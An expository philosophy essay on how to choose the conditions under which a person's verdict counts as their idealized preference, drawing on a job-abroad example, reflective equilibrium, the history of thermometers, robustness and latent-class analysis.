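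If she can't revise her standards, they become infallible, which is his other main complaint. Suppose she says that figures confuse her and that she trusts only decisions she makes without them. The tester would then have to leave her false belief about the rent uncorrected and count her refusal as what she really wants. Carlsmith points out that some people might endorse procedures that lock in false beliefs early. Someone who learned that their favorite way of reflecting would lead them to give up a cherished value could reasonably doubt the method instead of the value.

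Rosati's second tier offers some protection against this. The rent in Oslo is readily available information, so Ines would have to know it before her opinion about conditions counted. She would also have to be calm. But then someone other than Ines has chosen the conditions under which she chooses the conditions. That is probably acceptable for obvious requirements, since few people would object to her being awake and undrugged. It is harder to accept for calm, which is one of the conditions in dispute.

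### Asking an idealized person

Choosing the conditions by asking what an idealized Ines would choose is circular, because the tester must already know the right way to idealize her to know which version of her to ask. The proposal is a natural response when someone endorses a procedure that would keep them ignorant, on the grounds that they wouldn't endorse it if they knew more.

One could try to escape the circle by requiring self-ratification, which means that the person who comes out of an idealization process endorses that process. This requirement does rule some conditions out. Suppose the tester could ask Ines, in four different situations, where she thinks people make the best decisions about moving abroad:

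| Ines's situation | Conditions she endorses | Self-ratifying? |
|---|---|---|
| Tired and under pressure from her brother | Calm and briefed at home | No |
| Calm and briefed at home | Calm and briefed at home | Yes |
| After a year in Oslo | After a year in Oslo | Yes |
| After a month of isolation with a sect | After a month of isolation with a sect | Yes |

Three of the four pass, including the sect, because a process that leaves someone caring above all about Y also gives them a reason to be glad of it, since they would otherwise have gone on neglecting Y. A brainwasher could also instill gratitude for the brainwashing. In Carlsmith's example, a novel that contains no false statements regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She thinks the novel would corrupt her, but after reading it she would think it had opened her eyes. Self-ratification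 favors the later opinion only because she would hold it after going through the process.

Another way to avoid the circularity is to have a further process check each process. The tester asks Ines for her conditions, then asks under which conditions she would trust that answer, and so on. Each answer could rest on a mistake that another round would correct. Carlsmith imagines settling what is valuable by having ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, while another ten copies check every step. He then wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, and says that it feels like a game of naming the largest number.

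If the extra rounds stopped changing the answer, as Carlsmith allows they might, the stopping point would not matter much. Otherwise, somebody has to choose one. Nick Tarleton says that under Yudkowsky's proposal, people's wishes are "extrapolated once and acted on". This ends the regress only by stipulation, and it makes the first extrapolation very important.

The regress is more serious on the constituting view than on the tracking view. If there is an independent fact about what is good for Ines, checking can stop once the remaining errors are too small to matter. On the constituting view, choosing a final process partly determines what is good for her. Carlsmith concludes that people sometimes have to create their standards by choosing them. He suggests treating idealized versions of oneself as advisers one may ignore. A predictor could still tell Ines what such an adviser would say,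 but she would have to decide how much weight to give the advice.

### Small steps

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Carlsmith that the appeal to an idealized self does not work as a definition of what is good. In a reply, he defended it as a useful heuristic for people who are poorly placed to work out what is good directly. He argued that they can hope to take small steps, each of which endorses the next, but should not accept just any idealization that endorses itself. Carlsmith thought this version of the idea was reasonable and worth deferring to.

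Ines, tired and annoyed, can probably see that she should sleep before deciding. Once rested, she can see that she should check the rent. After finding that she was wrong about it, she may wonder what else she has wrong and ask her brother to leave her in peace for a week. She approves each step before she takes it, which makes this test much harder to pass than self-ratification. Nobody who is merely tired would agree to be isolated with a sect for a month to think more clearly, and the altruist who has heard about the novel wouldn't agree to read it.

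A tester could run this procedure by offering one change at a time and recording which ones Ines accepts. The predictor would have to predict her verdict at the end of the sequence. She could correct a bad standard along the way, which the procedure with fixed conditions doesn't allow. This procedure also starts with someone the tester can ask, whereas the appeal to an idealized self does not.

Small steps can add up to a large change. Suppose each step leaves 97% of a person's remaining original commitments intact, so the person has little reason to refuse it. After 30 steps, only about 40% are left (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40). The person at the start might have refused to become the person at the end, even though the person at each stage approved the next step. Sects also recruit gradually, with a dinner, then a weekend, then a month. The tester could require the original Ines to approve every step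 as well, but if she was ignorant or tired at the start, she might block later steps that would have helped her.

Christiano expected a very simple version of the idea to lose its value quickly, once people had taken a few steps and fixed the most obvious and urgent problems with their situation. They would then face hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best, and eventually about what is good. He also thought that even the apparently simple steps involve value judgments, because a person is not a single coherent entity, and different processes can balance their conflicting desires differently.

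This could happen to Ines within a fortnight. Once she has slept, read the figures and had a week without her brother's calls, she might approve of spending a trial month in Oslo to learn what the work is like. She might equally approve of spending that month with her parents to learn how much they need her. The month in Oslo would probably strengthen her interest in the job, while the month with her parents would probably strengthen her attachment to home. She has to answer the hospital before she could do both.

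## Reflective equilibrium between theory, proxies and judgments

Ines could not use her existing standards to choose between a month in Oslo and a month with her parents. A tester choosing between P1, the calm and briefed verdict, and P2, the verdict after a year abroad, is in much the same position. People in this position can use reflective equilibrium, a method in which they adjust the principles and particular judgments they already have to one another until they fit, rather than looking for a starting point that nobody could doubt.

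The philosopher Nelson Goodman described how the method works in logic. Someone might accept the rule that if most As are Bs and most Bs are Cs, then most As are Cs. But most kings are men and most men are commoners, and nobody will conclude that most kings are commoners, so they should reject the rule. Sometimes people should reject the inference instead. A gambler who expects red because black has come up five times should give up that expectation if he accepts that each spin is independent of the last. Goodman thought that rules and inferences need no justification beyond the agreement between them that such adjustments produce.

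John Rawls brought the method into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he started from considered judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, not scared or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. In a narrow equilibrium, someone finds principles that match these judgments and makes only minor corrections. In a wide equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology, and may change their mind completely. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every alternative.

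Rawls's requirements to be informed and calm apply to the person choosing the principles, so they need not favor P1, even though idealization theories differ on whether to include these same conditions. A tester can be calm and still judge that a frightened patient's verdict should count. The requirement to have nothing at stake is more restrictive. A company that sells predictor A gains if P1 is the right proxy, so someone else should choose the proxy.

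### Two rounds with the job abroad

The employer who sent 100 people abroad can adjust her theory of which verdicts count, the proxy she uses, and her judgments about particular cases, but not the answers people gave. She may decide that someone's refusal doesn't count, but she can't record it as a "yes", even if her theory implies one.

She starts with the theory that a verdict counts if the person is calm and accurately briefed, and with P1 as her proxy. She is sure that a verdict doesn't count if the person was drunk, had the rent wrong, or had just spent a month isolated with a sect. She is fairly sure that a homesick person's verdict doesn't count either, because homesickness is a mood. The theory fits all these judgments, since people who are drunk or homesick aren't calm and the sect's recruits have heard only one side.

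In round one, she collects both verdicts from everyone and looks at the 35 people who changed their minds. One of them, Tomas, read in his briefing that he would work nights for two weeks a month. He slept on it and accepted. After a year he says the job isn't worth it, because he can't sleep during the day and dreads every night shift. Her theory implies that his original acceptance is the verdict that counts. She is much more confident that it isn't than she is in the theory, so she revises the theory. A verdict now counts if the person is calm, informed and has lived with the option, and P2 becomes the proxy.

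In the second round, the new theory conflicts with two of her other judgments. She had planned to ignore homesick verdicts, and Pavel refuses the job at the end of his year because he is miserable every Sunday. But she trusts Tomas because he has found out what the job does to his days, and Pavel has found out the same about his Sundays. Homesickness, unlike drunkenness, is part of living abroad for him. This time she keeps the theory and gives up the judgment, and she stops treating homesickness as a lack of calm.

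The sect is harder to accommodate, because a recruit who has spent a year there has lived with the option and may calmly recommend it. The employer won't accept that recommendation, so she changes the theory again. Experience now counts when it teaches people what an option is like, but not when it only changes what they care about. She interviews the 35 and concludes that 22 learned something about the job or the place, while the other 13 had made new attachments or lost old ones. She now uses P2 as the proxy for the 22 and P1 for the 13.

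Suppose predictor A matches the later verdicts of 3 of the 22 and the earlier verdicts of 11 of the 13. Predictor B matches the later verdicts of 18 of the 22 and the earlier verdicts of 3 of the 13. Each is also right about 56 of the 65 people who never changed their minds.

| Proxy | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: P1 for everyone | 86 | 63 |
| After round one: P2 for everyone | 61 | 84 |
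| After round two: P2 for the 22, P1 for the 13 | 70 | 77 |

As with the choice of briefing, the employer should finish revising before she sees these scores.

The weakest part of her theory is its treatment of the 13. If attachments formed abroad don't count, it is unclear why attachments formed at home should. Ines loves her parents because she grew up with them, not because she learned some fact about Lisbon. A third round would probably start with this problem.

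### Support from outside the cases

The employer distinguished learning from changing in order to fit her judgments about Tomas and the sect, so the fit is unsurprising. To address this problem, the philosopher Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, proposed that background theories should support the principles on grounds partly independent of the judgments the principles were chosen to match. If the employer's only reason for thinking that experience teaches people about themselves is her judgment about Tomas, the general claim gives that judgment no further support.

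She does have some independent support from Sobel's argument that better conditions help people want an option as it really is. That argument doesn't involve night shifts or sects, and it favors conditions that teach someone over conditions that merely change them. She can also test her explanation on the next 100 applicants by expanding the briefing to cover whatever the 22 say they learned, including through a trial fortnight of night shifts. If she is right, the number of people whose two verdicts differ should fall from 35 toward 13. If it stays near 35, either people can't learn these things from a briefing or the 22 were wrong about why they changed their minds.

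The employer could also use other people's judgments about cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Baderin's proposal to use the public's judgments, because a philosopher's own judgments may already reflect their principles. The employer could ask 200 people who have never heard her theory which of Tomas's verdicts she should rely on. If most chose his original acceptance, she would have good reason to reconsider round one.

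Some philosophers of science recommend a similar exchange between theory and data for measuring well-being. *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* (2022) quotes Anna Alexandrova's advice to work both "from below", starting with existing evidence, and "from above", starting with philosophical theories. It also notes that researchers need some account of well-being before they can tell whether they are measuring it correctly.

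### Choosing a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Physicists once had a very similar problem with measuring temperature, and they made progress on it. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang tells the story in his book *Inventing Temperature*, and NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, explain what he calls the problem of nomic measurement. Nobody can observe temperature directly, so scientists infer it from something they can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury. They need a law connecting the two, but they would already have to know the temperature to test that law.

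Thermometers filled with different liquids all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but they disagreed widely in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter by mixing hot and cold water. On his scale, which ran from 0 to 80, a mixture of equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should have been at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc preferred mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption and thought the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated. De Luc's test depended on a theory of heat, much as the employer's test depends on a theory of which verdicts count.

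In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest requirement, which he called comparability: thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other, whatever the true temperature is. But when an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other up to roughly 340°C. Regnault therefore rejected mercury for high temperatures and used air. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that he had shown air thermometers to be more consistent than the alternatives, but had not proved that they were correct. He also had not established that air expands evenly as it warms.

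Regnault used a mercury thermometer inside his air thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in some thin tubes. Chang considers this legitimate, partly because the tubes held so little air that an error would hardly matter, and partly because Regnault was checking whether the final readings agreed. A tester can likewise rely on a doubtful method for a minor part of a test if a mistake there would not change the result.

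A tester can also apply Regnault's requirement. Suppose two writers independently prepare accurate briefings about the job, and 100 people give a calm verdict after reading each one. If 20 people change their verdict between the two briefings, but only 5 do when they read the same briefing twice, then "calm and briefed" does not specify a single instrument, just as "mercury in glass" did not. The tester would have to specify the briefing more precisely or use another proxy.

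The comparison also helps explain how someone can begin with judgments they can't prove. People could tell hot from cold by touch before they had thermometers, and they later corrected touch with instruments that were themselves based on it. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast describes as beginning from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it. His own example, in NYU's notes, is that he can see the scratches on his glasses through those same glasses. The employer's judgment that drunk verdicts don't count resembles an early judgment that boiling water is hotter than ice. Her judgment was good enough to start with, and later results could have corrected it, as they corrected her judgment about homesickness.

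However, comparability mainly rules candidates out. Chang observes that several types of thermometer might each have passed Regnault's test while disagreeing with one another, or that none might have passed. With verdicts, several conflicting sources seem likely to pass. The sect's recruits probably would, and so might people who had spent a year in either of two similar hospitals abroad.

Regnault also relied on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation. Hardly anyone doubts this about temperature, but it is much less obvious that Ines has exactly one idealized preference about Oslo. Two inconsistent verdicts might therefore show that she has none.

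The most important difference is that temperature did not depend on Regnault's choice (ice melted before anyone built a thermometer), so later scientists could discover whether he had chosen well. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature using the theory of heat and work, without relying on any particular substance. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, he and James Joule then showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the new scale for practical purposes. On the tracking view, a better theory of what is good for people could similarly vindicate or discredit P1. But on the constituting view, no fact about Ines's good exists before the right conditions are fixed, so P1 cannot be confirmed this way.

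### Equilibrium as a method and as a condition

A theorist can use reflective equilibrium to justify a choice of conditions, as the employer did by adjusting judgments about whose verdicts count. A theorist can also make equilibrium one of the conditions, so that Ines's verdict counts only once her principles and choices fit together, which she achieves by adjusting her views about work, family and Norway. These uses are easy to confuse because both involve someone reflecting.

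Each use is reasonable by itself. Ines may believe that adult children should live near their parents, but also that her brother was right to move to Brazil. If she noticed the conflict, she might change her verdict on Oslo, so a tester has some reason to wait until she has resolved it. The employer also needs some way to choose conditions, even if her theory eventually gives no special weight to the verdicts of reflective people.

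The argument becomes circular again if the same principle has to support both uses. Suppose she says that Ines's verdict counts because Ines reached it in reflective equilibrium. Asked why equilibrium gives a verdict authority, she answers that she reached that belief in equilibrium herself. Her answer supports her theory only if beliefs reached in equilibrium deserve special trust. If her reason for trusting them is the theory she applied to Ines, she is assuming what she set out to defend. Someone who favors spontaneous decisions could defend his view the same way, by saying that he spontaneously judges that spontaneous verdicts count.

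She can avoid this by claiming less for her own equilibrium, namely that her theory is the one best supported by the cases and arguments she has considered, and that she will revise it if someone produces a better argument. This is an ordinary claim about evidence and doesn't imply that reflecting makes anything true. She can then defend the condition on Ines separately, for instance by arguing that people whose principles conflict with their choices tend to regret those choices. She would use reflective equilibrium to weigh that argument, but wouldn't cite it as a reason for the condition.

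### Coherence from a bad start

Brandt, whose own theory required people to confront the facts vividly, objected that nobody had given a reason to think people's most confident judgments are the most credible. Making those judgments consistent might produce no more than a coherent fiction. Defenders reply that in a wide equilibrium each judgment has to survive rival theories and arguments, and that someone who has tested their judgments this way usually has a more credible view than someone who hasn't.

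This reply helps with some judgments more than others. The employer has independent evidence for ignoring drunk verdicts, since drunk people also make mistakes on questions with known answers. She has no such evidence for ignoring the new attachments of the 13 people, and fitting that judgment into a theory doesn't provide any. Brandt's objection is therefore most serious for the judgments that separate rival idealization theories.

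Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raise a related objection. Someone could be informed, calm and disinterested, and still be confident that morality requires killing people at random. Under Rawls's requirements, this would count as a considered judgment. Kelly and McGrath conclude that people should start only from judgments they are justified in holding.

Many defenders reject this restriction because deciding which judgments are justified is part of what reflection is for. This reply is especially strong here, since a tester who could already tell which judgments about conditions were justified would hardly need the method. But without the restriction, the sect's leader could reach equilibrium by holding on to his certainty that people think clearly only after a month in his care and bringing everything else he believes into line with it. According to T. M. Scanlon, others don't have to accept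 that the leader is justified just because he has searched conscientiously for equilibrium. They can ask where his reasoning departed from theirs and who made the better decision at that point. This is sensible, but it implies that reaching equilibrium is not enough to justify a choice of conditions.

Carlsmith's worry applies even to people who start well. Reflective equilibrium requires balancing simple principles against faithfulness to particular judgments, and different balances can lead to different results. In a field with known right answers, people could adopt whichever balance has been most accurate. Carlsmith asks why they should then use the same balance for questions of value, since on the constituting view there is nothing for it to be accurate about.

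### What simulations of reflection show

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned this balance into a formula. Their simulated person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences the person accepts, and a theory meant to systematize them. The combination receives a score:

*Z* = *α*A × account + *α*S × systematicity + *α*F × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory's implications match the person's current commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness measures how many of the original commitments survive. The weights on these three measures add up to 1. The program finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes.

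Carlsmith's worry is easy to reproduce with this formula. Suppose the employer's first and last theories have the following scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and briefed verdicts count | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Experience counts if it teaches | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues used weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, which give the first theory the higher score, 0.785 to 0.67. Swapping the first two weights puts the second theory ahead, 0.75 to 0.725. The first theory's proxy favors predictor A and the second's favors predictor B, so a preference for simpler theories could decide which predictor passes. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should fix the weights, the weights should depend on the topic, or each person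 may choose them. They also find that the common complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative depends on the weights, since giving faithfulness more weight makes the method more conservative.

The model behaves roughly as defenders of the method hope. In one example, the person starts with contradictory commitments and resolves the contradiction by dropping the one that fits worst with the others. From 500 random sets of starting commitments, the process reached the highest possible score 95% of the time. But in another example, two end states were equally good, and a random choice determined which the person reached.

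Later simulations with the same model examined what happens when people start from different commitments. When two randomly chosen starting points each led to a single end state, they reached the same one only about a quarter of the time. Reflection still reduced disagreement, raising the share of pairs with logically compatible commitments from 7% to 31%. Hundreds of starting points typically led to only about 22 end states, so the method seems to rule out many positions without selecting a single one.

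*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a rival model in which people meet cases one at a time, much as the employer did. Each of ten simulated people has a rule made up of a central example and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. When an intuition about a case conflicts with the rule, the person can ignore the intuition, choose a new central example, change the limit, or postpone the case. Everyone is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium eventually.

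The ten people rarely reached the same equilibrium. When their starting rules varied, they ended in nearly ten different equilibria. Starting from the same rule helped, but even people who also had the same intuitions and saw the cases in the same order could diverge, because they might resolve a conflict differently and then face later cases with different rules. Having more intuitions generally increased divergence, since it created more conflicts to resolve. The group converged well only when its members shared a great deal, including how they resolved conflicts and which features they thought mattered most.

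These results may exaggerate how much real testers would disagree. The simulated people never reconsider a case once they have classified it, which could give early choices too much influence. They also never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation would make their views converge faster. But order affects real people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and expertise did not reduce the effect.

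The employer met Tomas before she thought about the sect's recruits. If she had thought about the recruits first, she might have decided that the conditions must never change what a person cares about. She would then have been suspicious of the year abroad, and might have dealt with Tomas by improving the briefing and keeping P1. She could test how much the order mattered by giving the same cases to several colleagues in different orders and having them work separately. If they settle on different conditions, B's win by 77 to 70 may depend on which of the 35 people she interviewed first.

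## Agreement among several proxies as evidence

The employer could also use several proxies instead of one. Suppose Ines accepts the Oslo job when she is calm and briefed, accepts it again after a trial month there, and has an old friend who also thinks she should go. The briefing may have left something out, the month may have changed what she cares about, and the friend may be guessing. But these weaknesses are different, so they are unlikely to have led to the same wrong answer by accident. A tester who can't justify any one set of conditions might therefore trust a verdict that people reach under several very different ones.

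In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt called results of this kind robust, and argued that robustness helps people tell what is real from artifacts of their methods. People are confident a table is there partly because they can see and feel it, and few illusions would fool both senses in the same way.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose each proxy is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is right, and the tester begins by thinking "yes" and "no" equally likely. If the errors are independent, three proxies will all be "yes" with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 when "yes" is right, and with probability 0.2³ = 0.008 when it is wrong. So if all three are "yes", the probability that "yes" is right is:

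0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 0.008) = 98.5%

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that all three share one source. Perhaps Ines and her friend both got their picture of the job from the same recruiter, who also arranged her trial month. Three proxies with one source count as one proxy, so the probability becomes:

(0.7 × 0.512 + 0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.520 + 0.3 × 1) = 90.1%

If the proxies always share one source, three provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is 80%. The next table shows the same calculation for other numbers of proxies.

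| Proxies, all "yes" | Independent | 30% chance of one shared source | Always one shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 88.7% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 90.1% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88.6% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 84.0% | 80% |

When proxies might share a source, confidence in the answer they agree on peaks at three proxies and then falls as more agree. Proxies that share a source always agree, while independent ones often don't, so agreement makes a shared source more likely. After three matching answers, the probability of a shared source has risen from 30% to 45%.

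*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a worse case, in which the shared fault makes the evidence worthless. Witnesses at a police lineup pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a badly run lineup, they pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of lineups are badly run and guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one lineup in 10,000 is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues note that under ancient Jewish law, a court acquitted a defendant if all the judges condemned him to death.

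Ines's proxies are especially likely to share a fault because two of them come from Ines. If her parents taught her that leaving home is a betrayal, she might refuse the job both when calm and after a month in Oslo, and she might have told her friend for years that she would never go. On the tracking view, all three proxies could contain the same mistake. Williams, who starts from a person's existing motivations, might instead say that loyalty to her parents is one of the things Ines cares about.

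### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long known that two measures can agree for reasons other than measuring the same trait. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed the standard way to check. Convergent validity is agreement between measures of the same trait that use different methods. Discriminant validity is the lack of strong agreement between measures of traits that are supposed to differ. To look for both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and tabulates all the correlations. Measures of one trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even when the measures of different traits share a method.

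Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed this check. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, researchers measured courtesy, honesty and other traits, once by asking classmates and once with a word-association test. On a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, classmates' ratings of courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy scores from the word test. The classmates had probably reported how much they liked each child overall.

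The employer can run a similar check. At each session, she could ask her 100 employees about the job abroad and about something unrelated, such as whether they want to join a new pension plan. If saying "yes" to the job correlates more strongly with saying "yes" to the pension plan in the same session than with saying "yes" to the job a year later, then much of what she has measured is how agreeable people felt that day.

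This is a useful way to find faults in a proxy, but it depends on knowing what counts as a fault. Campbell and Fiske acknowledge that the distinction between trait and method is relative to what the tester wants to measure. A tendency to agree with any statement spoils a test of political opinions, but it is what a researcher studying agreeableness wants to find. Calm raises the same question for idealized preferences. A tester who thinks calm is only one circumstance among many should add some anxious verdicts so that the effects of mood cancel out, while one who thinks calm is part of what makes a verdict count should exclude anxious verdicts as bad measurements. The correlations would be the same for both testers. Campbell and Fiske also advise choosing methods that suit the trait "as conceptualized", which for an idealized preference means consulting an idealization theory.

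They also suggest that when two methods fail to converge, researchers consider whether both methods are inadequate, only one is, or there is no single trait to measure. Any of these could explain why P1, the calm and briefed verdict, differs from P2, the verdict after a year abroad, for 35 of the employer's 100 people. The physicist Percy Bridgman had proposed a stricter rule in 1927, that each set of measuring operations defines its own concept. Under that rule, P1 and P2 measure two different preferences, and their agreement about the other 65 people would not confirm anything about a third, idealized one.

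### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The earlier calculation assumed the figure of 80%. Researchers can sometimes estimate how accurate several measures are from the pattern of agreement among them, without knowing the right answers. Medical researchers do this with latent-class analysis when no perfect test for a disease exists. They assume that patients belong to two hidden groups, or latent classes, and calculate which error rates would best explain the test results.

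A simplified version shows how it works. Let *a* be a proxy's accuracy, and let *g* = 2*a* − 1 be its advantage over guessing, which is 1 for a proxy that is always right and 0 for a coin toss. Assume that the proxies make their errors independently and are as likely to be wrong when the right answer is "yes" as when it is "no". If *r* is the rate at which proxies 1 and 2 agree, then:

2*r* − 1 = *g*₁ × *g*₂

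P1 and P2 agree for 65 people out of 100, so *g*₁ × *g*₂ = 0.30. Both proxies could be right about 77% of the time, or one could always be right and the other right 65% of the time. Two proxies are therefore not enough to determine how accurate each one is.

Suppose the employer adds a third. P3 is the verdict of a close friend of each person, who reads the same briefing and judges whether the person should go. P3 agrees with P1 for 80 people and with P2 for 61, which gives 0.60 for the first pair and 0.22 for the second. Now she can calculate:

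*g*₁² = (0.30 × 0.60) ÷ 0.22 = 0.82

So *g*₁ is about 0.90, and P1 is right 95% of the time. The same method gives 67% for P2 and 83% for P3, and none of these estimates requires knowing what any of the 100 people really wanted.

The full method allows a proxy to have different error rates for "yes" and "no". Three proxies can produce eight patterns of answers, and the frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so only seven are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns, namely the share of people for whom "yes" is right and two error rates for each proxy. Seven frequencies are just enough to find seven unknowns, so they can't also be used to check whether the errors were independent.

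The calculation has a second solution, because the square root of 0.82 can also be −0.90. In that case, all three proxies are wrong more often than right. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation*, which applies the method to genetic tests, describes such pairs of solutions as mirror images that usually fit the data equally well. Researchers choose the more plausible one, since a laboratory is far more likely to detect 90% of cases than to have a false-positive rate of 90%. The employer could reasonably do the same, but she would be relying on what she already believes about people's verdicts.

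The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that it often fails in medicine, because different tests may detect the same substance, or may all work better on severe cases. Suppose three proxies are each right 70% of the time. The first two share so many mistakes that they agree 90% of the time, while the third's mistakes are independent of theirs. The formula then wrongly estimates an accuracy of 95% for each of the first two and 59% for the third.

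The employer's estimates could easily be wrong in this way. Tomas accepted the job before he knew what night shifts would do to him, and a friend reading the same briefing could make the same mistake. P1 and P3 would then agree because both depend on the briefing. Suppose that, for each person, the employer had instead asked a colleague from the year abroad, and that these colleagues agreed with P2 for 80 people and with P1 for 61. The formula would now give P2 an accuracy of 95% and P1 an accuracy of 67%. Predictor A does better against P1 and predictor B does better against P2, so whether the employer asks a friend at home or a colleague abroad could decide which predictor passes.

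Using all four proxies would help, because their answers form 16 patterns, so 15 frequencies are free to vary and there are only nine unknowns. The employer could use the remaining six to look for shared errors. But it helps to know in advance which tests are likely to fail together, and medical researchers can often work this out from how the tests function. For example, *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study of typhoid in Nairobi, treats its three tests as independent because each detects something different in the patient's body. The employer has much less information for judging whether a friend's errors resemble the person's own.

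Even with independent errors, the method only divides people into two groups and does not identify what each group's members have in common. The 100 people might be divided by whether they would be better off abroad, or equally by whether they like novelty. If novelty-seekers tend to say "yes" every time, and their friends and colleagues know this, the four proxies could measure a taste for novelty very accurately. Janes and Pepe (2007) conclude in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* that researchers need a clear clinical definition of the disease, as well as knowledge of how the tests work, to justify their assumptions about how test results depend on one another. Doctors can usually supply such a definition. The corresponding definition for an idealized preference would specify which conditions are right.

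### Accuracy about what?

All of these calculations assume that a proxy is right or wrong about something. That fits the tracking view, on which Ines's verdicts are like witness reports, and agreement among them is good evidence if they did not all make the same mistake.

On the constituting view, there is no independent fact for the proxies to agree about. If the right conditions are being calm and briefed, P1 is the idealized preference, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is 80% or 95% accurate. P2, the verdict after a year abroad, is then useful only for guessing what P1 would have been. If the right conditions include a year abroad, P2 is the idealized preference instead. Agreement between P1 and P2 can't show which conditions are right, because both sets of conditions then give the same answer.

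Several proxies can still be useful to someone who holds the constituting view. Such a person may have already decided that the right conditions include knowing every relevant fact, which nobody can bring about. Two briefings by different writers and a long interview would then each approximate those conditions. Each could be more or less accurate about the verdict Ines would give if she knew every relevant fact, so agreement among them would be evidence about that verdict. The agreement would support the prediction claim but not the authority claim, that Ines's verdict under those conditions is the one that counts.

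She could also hold that agreement among the proxies is what makes something an idealized preference, so that Ines has one about Oslo only if P1, P2 and her friend's verdict all match. Agreement would then be a requirement for an idealized preference rather than evidence of one, just as passage by a second chamber is a requirement for a bill to become law in many countries. But the list of proxies would then be part of the idealization theory, and it would need a defense like any other set of conditions.

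### Choosing the proxies

Testers have to decide which proxies to include. Few would include verdicts from people who are drunk, panicking or have just spent a month with a sect. If every remaining proxy requires calm, their agreement is no evidence that calm matters. A patient with severe breathlessness might calmly give three doctors the same verdict because the patient was breathing easily each time.

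Shared assumptions can be hard to notice even in a field that argues about them constantly. Wimsatt's example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can favor one group of organisms over another. By the late 1970s several biologists, some sympathetic to the idea, had built mathematical models of it. Nearly all the models implied that group selection would rarely matter, and because they differed in many respects, the result looked robust. Then Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection had strong effects. He went on to examine 12 of the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared, all of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of the five.

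One way to avoid this is to add a proxy only if it could rule out a particular explanation of the agreement so far. Jonah Schupbach developed an account of this kind in 2018, and Harris discusses its limits when applied to scientific models in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025). If Ines has refused the job three times, each time after talking to her brother, a fourth refusal after another of his calls would add almost no evidence. A refusal after two weeks without hearing from him would rule out the explanation that she was only giving in to him.

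This is better advice than just collecting more proxies, and it doesn't require an estimate of how independent they are. But the tester has to decide which explanations to rule out. Her verdict seems discredited if she refused because her brother was pressing her, but not if she refused because she had read the rent table. Nearly every idealization theory gives the same answer about false information, but a tester would have to choose between theories to deal with family pressure, homesickness and breathlessness.

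### Measures of well-being

Psychologists can't observe well-being directly, so for decades they have used agreement among measures to study it. According to *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron 2016), researchers treat a questionnaire as valid if a plausible theory inspired it, people's answers to its questions fit together statistically, and its scores vary in ways that agree with what researchers already know.

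The Satisfaction with Life Scale, for example, has five items. When Ed Diener and colleagues introduced it in 1985, they found that a single underlying factor accounted for 66% of the variation in people's answers. They also compared its scores with ratings from long interviews with 53 elderly people in Illinois and found a correlation of 0.43, which is adequate by the standards of the field.

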